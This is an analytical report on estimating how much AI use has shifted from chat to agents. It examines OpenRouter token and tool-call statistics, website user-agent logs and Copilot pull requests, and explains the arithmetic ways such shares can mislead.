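# Measuring AI agent use from outside: token shares, web traffic and pull requests

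## What outsiders can count, and how a count goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over several steps using software tools. It can search files, run programs or open web pages, and it chooses each step based on the last result. In chat, by contrast, a person writes a message and the model answers it. Outsiders have difficulty measuring how far AI use has shifted from chat to agents because the companies that develop the models hold the fullest records and choose what to publish.

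Outsiders therefore count traces that agents leave elsewhere: the text that intermediaries pass to models, automated visits to websites, and changes that agents propose to public code. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quantity that outsiders cannot observe.

### One coding task, step by step

A repair to astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and traced one of the runs round by round. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a description of a fault in astropy and worked on it for 31 rounds with no human intervention. It planned first, then in round 10 read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault. It wrote a debugging script in round 17, ran the tests in rounds 23 and 28, deleted its leftover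 files, and finished in round 31 with a summary of the fix. With a chatbot, a developer would have pasted in some code, received a suggestion, and done the rest by hand.

Most of those rounds involved a tool call, which is a model's structured request that outside software do something, such as run code or fetch a page. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. Its request names a tool and supplies the arguments. The application then runs the tool and sends the model a new message containing the original prompt, everything since, and the result. This repeats until the model replies without another tool call.

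That repeated sending is why agents use so much text. AI companies count and bill text in tokens, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly three quarters of an English word. A model receives input tokens and generates output tokens, which include any intermediate working a reasoning model writes before its answer.

In an invented example, the first request of a 31-round task holds 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. The last request holds 65,000 tokens, but the model processes 1,085,000 input tokens over the whole task because it rereads the earlier material in every round. A 62-round task would need about 4.1 million, nearly four times as many, because the total grows roughly as the square of the number of rounds if each round adds the same amount. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn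 chat about code.

Most of this is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. Providers store that work and charge less for these cached prompt tokens. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that the discount does not reduce the number of tokens processed.

Some developers reach their models through an API routing platform such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from many applications to many companies' models. This is the first point at which an outsider can count requests. If the astropy repair had gone through such a platform, its log would hold an entry for each request. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter entries that contained the time, the model, the token counts and whether the request invoked tools, but not the text. This kind of log leaves out some of an agent's work. For instance, when a model uses Anthropic's own web search,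 one request from the application can set off several searches inside Anthropic's systems before any reply comes back.

In everyday work, the agent would probably also look something up, such as another library's documentation. The website's server then records a visit, and so does any network firm that carries the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare. The visiting software usually sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that can identify it.

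Many AI visits to websites are not part of an agent's task. Some come from crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk for model training or a search index, without a user waiting for each page. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for its training crawler and ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page to answer someone's question in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise separates ClaudeBot from Claude-User. These user-triggered requests are closer to agent use than crawler visits are, but they are an imperfect measure of it because a single chat question can trigger one.

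The astropy run ended with a corrected file, which was all the experiment required. A working developer would also want the fix in the project, and would usually submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository that others can review before it is merged. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages, from creating a separate branch through commits and discussion to the merge. GitHub, which hosts code, also sells a coding agent called Copilot. When the agent starts work, it creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/" and opens a draft pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). Anyone can see the branch name if the repository is public, but only GitHub and the repository's members can see it if the repository is private.

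### Whose help an outsider still needs

"Without developer cooperation" here means that OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers don't have to hand over anything. But a router still has to release its token counts, a network firm has to release its traffic figures, and a code host has to keep its public records open to searches.

All of these companies have a financial interest in agents. OpenRouter takes a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, so it earns more as they use more. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). Three people from OpenRouter and two from Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, wrote *State of AI*. Cloudflare sells services that detect and block bots. GitHub charges for Copilot's agent partly by the tokens it processes (GitHub,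 *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*). These interests are a reason to examine which figures the companies release and how they distinguish agents from people, though they don't make the figures wrong.

Model and agent developers also affect the count indirectly, because they choose the name their software gives. For *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) built a small documentation site and gave nine coding agents the same prompt to get the documentation from it. Only Aider put its own name in the user-agent string. Anthropic's Claude Code appeared as "axios/1.8.4", the name of a general-purpose library that many ordinary programs use, and two others appeared as "curl", a standard download tool. A site owner reading those logs could easily have mistaken most of the nine agents for routine scripts.

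### The share equation

Outside measurements mostly come as shares: agents account for such a percentage of tokens, visits or pull requests. Three things on each side produce that percentage:

**observed agent share = n_a·u_a·d_a / (n_a·u_a·d_a + n_h·u_h·d_h)**

Here n is the number of tasks, u is the number of units counted per task (tokens, page requests or pull requests), and d is the fraction of those units that the observer sees and labels correctly. The letters a and h stand for agent and human. A human task is one a person does directly, by chatting with a model, reading web pages or writing code.

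In an invented example, people delegate 10 of 100 tasks to agents and do the other 90 themselves. Each agent task produces 50 units and each human task produces 1, and the observer sees and labels everything correctly. The agents account for 500 of the 590 units, or 85%, although they did only 10% of the tasks. If each agent task then produces 100 units, perhaps because a new model reads more files before it edits anything, the agents' share rises to 92%, even though people still delegate only 10 tasks.

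| What the observer faces | Agent units counted | Human units counted | Observed agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agent tasks at 50 units, 90 human tasks at 1 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| Units per agent task double to 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| Agent tasks rise from 10 to 18 instead, still at 50 units | 900 | 82 | 92% |
| 10 agent tasks at 50 units, half the agent units go unseen | 250 | 90 | 74% |
| 10 agent tasks at 50 units, half the agent units pass for human | 250 | 340 | 42% |

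The two rows at 92% show the main difficulty. Dividing the agent term by the human term gives (n_a/n_h) × (u_a/u_h) × (d_a/d_h), and we can calculate only this product from a published share. To isolate the first ratio, which concerns delegation, an observer has to get the other two from another source or assume that they stayed constant.

The number of tokens an agent uses per task varies widely. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 did on the same problems. Token use could differ by as much as 30 times between runs of one model on one problem. Using more tokens did not reliably produce better results. The runs that used the most tokens were full of repeated views and edits of the same files, and the models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all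 of them solved. A platform's agent share could therefore rise because its customers switched to a model that uses more tokens, or because they gave agents harder problems and the agents struggled.

Page requests also vary, though less than tokens do. Given the same instruction, five of the agents Borysenko tested made one request, two made two, one made three and one made four. Pull requests are the steadiest of the three units. Copilot's cloud agent, for example, can open exactly one per task.

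The term d has two parts, coverage and recall. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that passes through the place where the observer counts. A developer who runs Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription sends nothing through OpenRouter, so that work is outside OpenRouter's coverage. Recall is the share of agent activity within coverage that the observer correctly labels as agent activity. Recall can be very low. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI systems that operate a web browser, tested seven such systems against Cloudflare's bot detection and reported that it caught one.

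The share of agent activity that a count detects can also rise suddenly. Anthropic gave Claude Code a distinct user-agent name in late March 2026, according to Siteline, a company that tracks AI visits to websites. Any count that relied on declared names would then have shown a surge, even if developers' use of the tool had not changed.

The equation leaves out false positives, which are units that the observer credits to an agent although no agent produced them. When a person produced the unit, the error moves it from the human count to the agent count, so the agent share comes out too high. The effect is worst where agents are scarce. If agents open 10 of 100 pull requests, and a labelling rule mistakes 5% of human pull requests for agents' work, the rule adds 4.5 false positives on average and the measured share rises from 10% to 14.5%. Counting crawlers as agents inflates a web count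 in a similar way.

The same count can include false positives and miss real agents. Wang (2026), in *The state of agent traffic in documentation (March 2026)*, sorted 790 million requests to documentation sites hosted by Mintlify and attributed 45.3% of them to AI agents. The count missed OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which sent no identifying name, so Wang reasonably concludes that the true share is probably higher. But Wang also attributes 199.4 million requests to Claude Code without listing the names that counted as Claude Code. In roughly the same period, Borysenko saw Claude Code's requests arrive under the name of a common library, "axios". If Wang counted that name, the total includes requests from some ordinary programs. Missing Codex would make the share too low and counting ordinary programs would make it too high, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which error is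 larger.

### Tasks, computing and supervision

Even a perfect count would be useful only for the question its unit fits. People who ask how much AI agents do may want to know how many tasks people delegate, how much computing the agents use, or how little supervision they get.

Pull requests come closest to measuring the number of delegated tasks, since each one usually corresponds to one assignment, but the match is rough. An agent that researches a repository and writes a plan may never open a pull request. GitHub also stops each session of its cloud agent after 59 minutes and advises customers to break complex work into smaller tasks, so the time limit can split one job into several pull requests.

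Tokens are the better guide to computing, but cached tokens can badly distort the count. On current leading models a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), and just under 90% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter in September 2026 were cached. Price is only a rough guide to computation, but counting all tokens equally surely overstates how much more computing an agent uses than a person in a chat window. The model also matters, because a small model uses far less computation per token than a large one.

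The three traces show little about how closely people supervise agents. *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, distinguishes agents inside the editor, which need the developer's active participation, from Copilot's cloud agent, which works in an isolated environment and returns a pull request. But the token log might look the same whether a developer approved every step of a 31-round repair or left the room. A "copilot/" branch is somewhat more informative because it indicates that the agent worked in the background. It does not show whether the person who merged the change read it line by line or only checked that the tests had passed.

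## OpenRouter's 2025 study: reasoning models and tool calls

In *State of AI* (December 2025), Aubakirova and colleagues analysed OpenRouter's records of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. Most of the analysis covers 13 months, from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025.

The records contained metadata but no text, so the topics had to come from a separate process. OpenRouter ran a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google service that sorts text into categories such as programming or role-play, and gave the team only the resulting labels. The service read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The sample amounts to about 2.5 million requests per billion, so chance error is tiny. Selection bias is a bigger concern, because OpenRouter classified text only from customers who had agreed to share it for analysis in return for lower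 prices, and companies with confidential code may well have declined.

The study's term for agent use is "agentic inference", in which models act by "planning, calling tools, or interacting across extended contexts". The team had no direct label for this, so it looked for indirect signals.

| Signal | Start | Late 2025 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served by reasoning models | Negligible | Over 50% | Share of all tokens |
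| Tokens in requests that ended in a tool call | No percentage in the text | Higher, no percentage in the text | Share of all tokens |
| Prompt length | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens | Average per request |
| Completion length | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens | Average per request |
| Programming | About 11% | Over 50% | Share of tokens, from the labelled sample |

### Tokens served by reasoning models

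Reasoning models' share of tokens rose from almost zero in early 2025 to more than half by November. According to the chart's caption, this share counts all the tokens that reasoning models served, not just the reasoning tokens, which are the intermediate working in their output. If a developer sends a reasoning model a 6,000-token prompt and gets back 400 tokens, 200 of them reasoning tokens, all 6,400 count.

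Reasoning models can handle half of a platform's tokens even when only about 3% of those tokens are reasoning tokens. SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents* summarises a talk in which Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and one of the study's authors, said that reasoning tokens were half of all output tokens. Prompts average about 6,000 tokens and completions about 400, so output makes up roughly 6% of all tokens and reasoning tokens roughly 3%.

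The reasoning-model share can also rise without any change in what people do. Suppose a writing app accounts for 10% of a platform's tokens and sends its customers' questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't produce separate reasoning. If the app's developer makes GPT-5 the default, that share goes up by 10 points even though the customers ask the same questions.

Something like this surely happened on a large scale in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues name two causes of the rise: the releases of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and users' growing preference for models that can keep track of multi-step work. The chart doesn't show how much each contributed. Some newer models let developers leave reasoning off, but their tokens would still count because the measure depends on which model served the request.

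Reasoning models' share of tokens is good evidence of which models developers chose, but weak evidence of agent use. A student can ask a reasoning model for a single proof without using tools or starting an agent loop. Most of the tokens in tool-enabled requests in early 2025 also went to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models and to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model.

### Tools offered and tools called

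Tool calls are much closer to what an agent does. When a model stops generating text, OpenRouter records a finish reason, usually that the model completed its answer but sometimes that it stopped to request a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated the share of all tokens that came from requests ending in a tool call. In the web edition of the study, they describe a consistent rise in this share through the year, apart from a spike in May that came largely from one big account.

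Models from different companies reported their finish reasons in different ways until OpenRouter began translating them into a common set during the study. OpenRouter's *Standardized finish reasons* (2025) announced the change on 23 January. If the team did not convert the older records, it would have missed some early tool calls, and the rise would look steeper than it was. But this could affect only about the first twelve weeks, and the growth continued long after them.

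A bigger problem is that tool calls occur in tasks of almost any size. OpenRouter's *Tool & Function Calling* gives a very small example, in which a user asks for the titles of some James Joyce books. The application sends the model the question and a description of a tool that searches Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The model's first reply calls the tool, and its second gives the titles. OpenRouter logs two requests, one of which ended in a tool call.

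In the invented 31-round coding task from earlier, the prompt grew from 5,000 to 65,000 tokens. The first 30 requests end in tool calls, with the same finish reason as the Joyce search, and the last ends in a written summary. If we count requests, 30 people who each look up one author produce as many tool calls as the whole coding task. If we count tokens, the coding task counts for more than those 30 lookups, because its tool-calling requests hold 1,020,000 input tokens. But 680 lookups with prompts of 1,500 tokens would add exactly as many. An outsider can't tell from either total whether one agent worked alone for an hour or hundreds of people each ran a quick search.

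The way tool calling works causes smaller distortions. The count leaves out the last request of a run, which has the longest prompt, because it ends in an ordinary answer. A model can ask for several tools in one reply, which still counts as one request. A developer can also force the model to call a particular tool, and the finish reason may look the same as when the model chose to call it.

The other measure is how many requests offer the model a tool, whether or not the model uses it. The study leaves this out because OpenRouter began recording it only in September 2025. Clark gave both figures in a 2026 talk, reported in SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*. According to the transcript in FindTube's *28 Trillion Tokens a Week*, the figures describe Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, and the chart ran to about March 2026.

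Out of every 100 requests to those models, 55 offered tools, and the model called a tool in about 46 of those 55 (83%). An observer would therefore measure tool use at 55% by counting offers but 46% by counting calls. The gap can be far wider where an application attaches tools to every message and its users mostly just chat.

Some of the 9 came from agent runs that did use tools. OpenRouter tells developers to include the tool descriptions in every request of a loop, so the last request of a successful agent run, which returns the final answer, also offers tools and ends without a call.

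If every task closes with one reply that calls no tool, the 83% figure implies 83 tool-calling requests for every 17 closing replies, or about five per finished answer, well beyond a single lookup. But very different mixtures of tasks can produce this average. Fifteen tasks with five tool-calling requests each would generate 90 requests, of which 75, or 83%, end in tool calls. Thirteen single lookups and two repairs of 31 requests each would generate 88 requests, of which 73, also 83%, end in tool calls. In the second mixture, the two repairs account for 70% of the requests, although 13 of the 15 tasks are quick searches.

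### Longer prompts and more programming

The average prompt on OpenRouter roughly quadrupled, to more than 6,000 tokens. Agents are an obvious possible cause, since their prompts include tool descriptions and grow with every round. But people also send long prompts when they paste in documents such as contracts, or when they continue a long chat, because chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message.

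Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while prompts on other topics stayed fairly short and grew little. That makes coding agents a likelier explanation for longer prompts than work in other fields, such as law. But code editors that attach more files to each question would also produce this pattern, as would developers who paste in more code because newer models can handle it.

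Completions grew from about 150 tokens to 400, and the study attributes most of this growth to reasoning tokens. Average completion length therefore adds little evidence beyond the reasoning-model share, because both rise when an application switches to a reasoning model.

The lengths are best read as approximate, because two of the study's figures conflict. Elsewhere, the study gives an average of a little over 5,400 tokens for prompt and completion together in late 2025, which is less than the figure for the prompt alone. The charts may average over different periods.

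Programming's rise from 11% to over 50% is the most striking topic figure, but the 11% is uncertain. The study dates it to "early 2025", but consistent topic labels began only in May, and according to the methods section, all the topic findings should be read as a picture of mid-2025. The study also describes programming's share as a share of tokens in the text but a share of queries in the caption, a difference that matters for the argument below.

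An agent's requests within one task usually begin with the same text, because each new round adds material at the end. With the 1,000-character limit, the classifier reads only that opening, so it would tend to give all the requests the same label, whatever the agent is doing by then. A coding agent that spends half its rounds reading about tax rules would still count as programming throughout. The programming label also covers both a beginner's question about Python and an agent's repair of a large library, so even a perfectly accurate programming share would measure subject matter rather than agent use.

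### Does the median request belong to an agent?

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from these signals that the median request is "no longer a simple question or isolated instruction" but part of an agent-like loop that calls tools and keeps track of its work over longer contexts.

Aubakirova and colleagues base their case on the signals moving together. New default models could explain the reasoning-model share, but would not by themselves make programming half of all tokens. Prompts could be longer because people paste in documents, but that doesn't cause tool calls. Growth in coding agents would explain all of these changes. In their announcement of the study, they call agentic inference the fastest-growing behaviour on OpenRouter and add that sessions have more turns. Turns per session would be better evidence than anything in the table above, but the study doesn't chart them.

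This is a persuasive argument that agent use grew, but it gives weaker support to the claim about the "median" request. A request either belongs to an agent's loop or it doesn't, so the claim can only mean that more than half of all requests do. The study's main shares are shares of tokens, and agents' requests tend to be very long, so agents' share of tokens is probably larger than their share of requests.

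In a hypothetical sample of ten requests, nine are chat questions of 500 tokens each and one is a 55,000-token step in an agent's run. The average length is 5,950 tokens, close to the average prompt in the study, and the agent accounts for 92% of the tokens. The median request, however, is a 500-token chat question. Every measure based on tokens could therefore suggest heavy agent use even when nine in ten requests come from people chatting.

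In the study, programming prompts averaged three to four times the length of general-purpose prompts. If programming had half of the tokens at that ratio, it had only 20 to 25% of the requests, and some of those were surely ordinary questions about code rather than agent work. Agents work on other subjects too, but the study presents programming as the main driver of the longer interactions it associates with agents, so other subjects seem unlikely to add enough requests to give agents a majority.

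Direct counts of requests support the same conclusion. SaaStr reports that, in the earlier of his two talks, Clark said the share of requests to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool call had risen from under 5% to well over 25% in about a year. Requests that end in an agent's closing answer are also part of the loop, so they should be added to that share. Clark's 2026 figures imply one closing answer for every five tool calls, which would raise 25% to 30%. Even if "well over 25%" meant 35%, the total would be 42%.

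Anthropic's models are probably not typical either, since programming and technology made up more than 80% of their tokens in the study. Most other models presumably made fewer tool calls, with exceptions such as MiniMax M2, a Chinese model specialised for agents. More than 80% of its requests ended in a tool call.

By spring 2026 the claim had become more plausible for Anthropic's models, because 55% of their requests offered tools. But 46% ended in a tool call, and some of the remaining 9% were chats in which the model had tools and didn't use them. Clark's figures don't show how many of that 9% belonged to loops, so it's unclear whether a majority of requests did. Aubakirova and colleagues had made their claim months earlier, and about all models.

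OpenRouter now warns in its *AI Model Rankings* that token volume "is also not a count of requests, users, or spend". Its live rankings show that token and request counts can diverge widely. In the week beginning 2 November 2026, Jev 1.13 received 636 million requests in the 10,000-token band of OpenRouter's chart of context lengths, more than any other model named in the chart, but was not among the week's top ten models by tokens. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received 252 million requests in that band and led the token ranking by a wide margin. According to OpenRouter, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, used request counts to measure how widely a model had spread.

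The study's claims are more cautious elsewhere. Its limitations section describes the results as "indicative behavioral patterns rather than definitive measurements", and its conclusion is only that there are many reasons to believe agentic inference will overtake human use, if it hasn't already. This weaker claim fits the evidence, at least if it refers to tokens.

Testing the stronger statement would require knowing where each request falls in a task. A final answer could then be counted with the tool calls before it, and a single search would not be mistaken for a long task. Tool-call finish reasons don't provide this information. OpenRouter later addressed the same problem differently, by labelling API keys as agent or human.

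## OpenRouter's 2026 split of tokens between agents and people

Every request to OpenRouter carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Each month, OpenRouter now labels each key as agentic, human or mixed, and adds up the tokens used by the keys with each label. *Cache is Crucial*, OpenRouter's newsletter of 8 October 2026, describes the method in a single sentence. OpenRouter bases the labels on signals such as how often a key is used to call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another.

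The number of turns helps distinguish a quick search from a 31-round repair, which a count of tool calls alone can't do. If the key is labeled agentic, the repair's closing summary also counts as agent use, even though it ends without a tool call.

### How a key gets its label

*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), an industry commentary, reports that OpenRouter combines seven behavioural signals into a weighted estimate and has not published the weights. Without them, nobody outside the company can reproduce the split. The newsletter names three of the signals. It doesn't state what score makes a key agentic rather than mixed, or how often the labels were right for keys whose real use OpenRouter knew.

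The missing details matter because a developer can use one key for very different activities. For example, a developer might use a single key in one month for 95 short chats and five runs of a coding agent. Each chat takes three requests of 1,000 tokens, and each run takes 31 requests and 1,085,000 tokens. The agent accounts for 95% of the key's tokens. But the average conversation has only 4.4 turns, and only 34% of the requests end in a tool call, so a score that averages over conversations might well classify the key as a person's.

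If OpenRouter labels the key human, it miscounts 5.4 million agent tokens as human use, whereas if it labels the key agentic, it miscounts only 285,000 chat tokens as agent use. If it labels the key mixed, all 5.7 million tokens are excluded from any comparison between agents and people.

Company keys are even harder to classify. A chat application can put thousands of customers behind one key, and their requests may arrive milliseconds apart. That traffic would look automated unless OpenRouter measures the gaps within each conversation. An agent whose user approves every step can pause for minutes, as a person typing would. A script that sends 50,000 product descriptions for translation calls no tools and has one turn per conversation, so it is neither an agent nor a person chatting. OpenRouter probably counts some of these scripts as human.

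Labeling whole keys also makes changes look more sudden than they are. If a company raises agents' share of its traffic from 40% to 60%, its key may cross a threshold, which moves all of its tokens from the human count to the agent count at once.

### From 8% to 76% in a year

In OpenRouter's newsletter, Peter Walker, the company's head of data, reports that agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on 6 February 2026 and used about seven times as many in the last week of September. The other two headline figures come from EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), a short news item that doesn't link to an OpenRouter page for them. They fit the rest of the series but are less well supported than Walker's figures.

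| Period | Agentic keys | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8% | All tokens | EconoTimes |
| 6 February 2026 | Pass human keys | Human keys | OpenRouter |
| 10 August 2026 | 5.2 times | Human keys | Walker's August charts |
| Last week of September 2026 | About 7 times | Human keys | OpenRouter |
| October 2026 | 76% of 790 trillion | All tokens | EconoTimes |

At a ratio of 7 to 1, agentic keys use 88% of the tokens used by agentic and human keys combined. This is consistent with the 76%, which is a share of all the platform's tokens, including those from mixed keys. If the ratio was still 7 to 1 in October, human keys used about 11% of all tokens and the remaining 13% came mostly from mixed keys. Some of that 13% may have come from resellers, which buy access to models and sell it on. OpenRouter's charts exclude resellers, but it's unclear from EconoTimes whether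 the 790 trillion includes them.

The same caution applies even more to the 8%. The other 92% covers human and mixed keys together, and we can't tell how much of it came from people without knowing the size of the mixed group.

The exact date in February also deserves less weight than it usually gets. If OpenRouter changes its labels on the first of each month, tokens from keys newly labelled as agentic would have started counting as agent use on 1 February. Walker's August figures were seven-day averages, and if the February series was too, the effect of the new labels would have spread over the first week of the month, which is when agents overtook people. Agents surely overtook people at around that time, but the new labels may have affected the exact day.

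The August figures reached the public mostly through a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter. PPC Land (2026) relayed the newsletter's finding that agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people and that agents' use had grown about 14-fold since February. Five reporting chains agree on the figures, but all five took them from Walker's data. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm the figures, although *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* treats them as cross-verified because of it.

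The commentary also gives the volumes as 7.3 trillion tokens a week for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, which can't be right, because SaaStr reported in June that OpenRouter expected to process about 28 trillion tokens in a single week. The numbers make sense as daily averages, which would add up to 61 trillion a week. That total falls between June's 28 trillion and the roughly 135 trillion a week that EconoTimes' figures imply for September. The 5.2-to-1 ratio is the same either way.

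People's use also grew, by a factor of 2.8 over the same six months, so agents' share rose because their use grew faster, not because people used OpenRouter less. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* reasonably warns that summer holidays lower human use in August, but the ratio of agent to human tokens kept rising after the holidays, from about 5 to about 7.

These figures cover only OpenRouter, whose customers are mainly developers. According to SaaStr, it handles roughly 1% of the world's AI model traffic.

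### Why 8% and over 50% can both be right

Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models served more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2025. According to EconoTimes, agentic keys accounted for only 8% of the platform's tokens in October. The two figures are at most a few weeks apart.

The reasoning-model share depends on which model answered, while the agentic share depends on how the API key was used. A person chatting with GPT-5 adds only to the reasoning-model share, and an agent built on an older model without reasoning adds only to the agentic share.

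The reasoning-model share would have overestimated agent use in late 2025 by a factor of about six, judged by OpenRouter's later labels. Even if every token from agentic keys had gone to a reasoning model, those keys would account for only 8 of the 50 percentage points. At least five in six of the tokens that reasoning models served must therefore have come from keys that OpenRouter labelled human or mixed.

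Those labels may have been too strict. Programming made up over half of tokens at the time, and its prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, which suggests that at least some came from agents. Many developers presumably used one key for both chat and agents and so were counted in the mixed group. The real share of agent tokens in October 2025 was therefore probably above 8%, though it is unlikely to have been near 50%.

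This also casts doubt on the 2025 study's claim that the median request was already part of an agent's loop. Agents' requests are longer than most, so agent keys, which had 8% of the tokens, should have accounted for less than 8% of the requests. The claim could be true only if human and mixed keys had many agent loops that the labels missed. The study's more cautious prediction, that agents would overtake people if they hadn't already, fits the data much better. By OpenRouter's count, agents overtook people about two months after the study came out.

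### Most agent tokens are text the model has read before

In September 2026, cached prompt tokens made up just under 90% of the tokens that agentic keys used. For human keys, fresh prompt tokens were still the majority.

The invented 31-round repair shows where such a high figure comes from. It contains only 65,000 tokens of distinct text, so 94% of its 1,085,000 input tokens are repetition. According to SaaStr's account of Clark's 2026 talk, the material that agents resend includes descriptions of tools and of the gateways that connect the model to outside services, as well as summaries of the skills available to it. An agent with 20,000 tokens of such material sends it 31 times in 31 rounds, whether or not it uses any of the tools.

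How much of the repetition is recorded as cached depends on the company that runs the model. The median provider on OpenRouter cached 44% of agents' prompt tokens in January and 85% in September. For the same 31-round repair, the January rate would give about 477,000 cached tokens and 608,000 fresh ones, while the September rate would give 922,000 and 163,000. The agent's work and the total of 1,085,000 tokens are the same in both cases. Better caching therefore can't by itself raise agents' share of all tokens, but it can raise the cached share, so the rise in that share from about 60% in January to nearly 90% is a poor measure of how agents' behaviour changed.

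According to PPC Land, the Andreessen Horowitz newsletter attributed nearly all of the relative growth in token use to cached tokens. OpenRouter's later figures roughly support this. In February, when agentic use drew level with human use, agentic keys used one token for every human token, and about 0.6 of it was cached. By late September they used seven, of which about 6.1 were cached. Cached tokens therefore account for about 5.5 of the 6 extra tokens, or about 92%.

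The large cached share of the extra tokens shows that agents reread a great deal, but not that their runs grew much longer. If caching had already worked as well in February as it did in September, and customers had given agents seven times as many identical tasks, 87% of the extra tokens would still have been cached, which is nearly the same result. We therefore can't use it to separate more delegation from more text per task, the same difficulty as in the share equation.

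The difference in cached share between the two kinds of key is also partly a result of how OpenRouter labels them. It identifies agentic keys by their long conversations and quick requests. Long conversations contain more repeated text, and quick requests are more likely to arrive before the provider deletes its stored copy, so both tend to raise the cached share.

### Who produces the output

Output tokens, including reasoning tokens, made up about 1% of agentic keys' tokens in September and about 12% of human keys' tokens. For the 31-round repair, 1% would be about 11,000 tokens, or about 350 per round, which is enough for a short explanation and a command, while a person usually wants a longer answer.

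We can use these figures to work out how much of the output came from each group. The table below sets total tokens at 1 for human keys and 7 for agentic keys. It divides agents' tokens into 87% cached, 12% fresh and 1% output, the rounded split in OpenRouter's cost example. OpenRouter says only that a majority of people's tokens are fresh, so the fresh share could be anything from 50% to 88%.

| Kind of token | Agentic keys | Human keys | Agents' share of the two |
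|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 7.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Cached prompt | 6.09 | 0 to 0.38 | 94% or more |
| Fresh prompt | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 49% to 63% |
| Output, including reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 37% |

Agents used 88% of the tokens but produced about 37% of the output (0.07 out of 0.19). If we exclude only cached tokens, their share is between 48% and 59%. Depending on which tokens are counted, the same month of data from one platform can support the claim that agents dominate, that agents and people are about level, or that people still get most of what the models write.

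The 37% is approximate. The ratio of 7 to 1 describes the last week of September, while the percentages describe the whole month. Rounding matters more. "Around 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which alone puts agents' share of output anywhere between 23% and 47%. If the ratio is also really 7.5 to 1 and the 12% is really 11.5%, agents' share rises to 49.5%, still slightly less than that of people's keys. The calculation also leaves out mixed keys, and a large group of these dominated by agents could put agents ahead.

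At these proportions, agentic keys would produce half of the output if they used 12 times as many tokens as human keys. That ratio rose from about 5 to about 7 between early August and late September, so it could reach 12 fairly soon.

The output share is no more accurate a measure of agent use than the token share, because it counts only what models write, and agents do much of their work by writing very little. A 350-token command that starts an hour of testing counts for less than a 600-token answer about holiday plans.

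### A February claim about output

According to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 25 February 2026), agent-driven workflows, described as those in which models carry out multi-step tasks autonomously, generated more than half of all output tokens on the platform. The article gives no source for the figure and doesn't explain how agents' tokens were distinguished from the rest.

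The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenRouter's labels. Agentic keys had passed human keys in total tokens less than three weeks before. If the two totals were still about equal, agents would have needed to devote about as large a share of their tokens to output as people did to produce half of the two groups' output. They would have needed a larger share still to produce half of the whole platform's output, which includes mixed keys. In September, people's share was about 12 times as large as agents', though the gap may well have been smaller in February. If the September proportions had already applied and agents had been ahead in total tokens by as much as 2 to 1, they would have produced about 14% of the two groups' output.

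Gülen's claim seems more likely to come from a mix-up than from a looser way of counting. Clark had said in an earlier talk that reasoning tokens were half of all output tokens, and the 2025 study had reported that reasoning models served more than half of all tokens. Replacing "reasoning" with "agentic" in either statement produces Gülen's claim. A looser count could still make the claim true. For example, the share would be far higher if every programming request were treated as part of an agent-driven workflow.

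### Reasoning tokens fall as agents take over

The 2026 figures show that the reasoning share of all tokens is a bad signal of agent use, though it is easy to treat it as one because reasoning models and agents became popular together. Output and reasoning tokens together make up 1% of tokens for agentic keys and 12% for human keys. If a platform with only human keys added seven times as many agent tokens, the combined share of output and reasoning would fall from 12% to 2.4% without anyone reducing the amount of reasoning.

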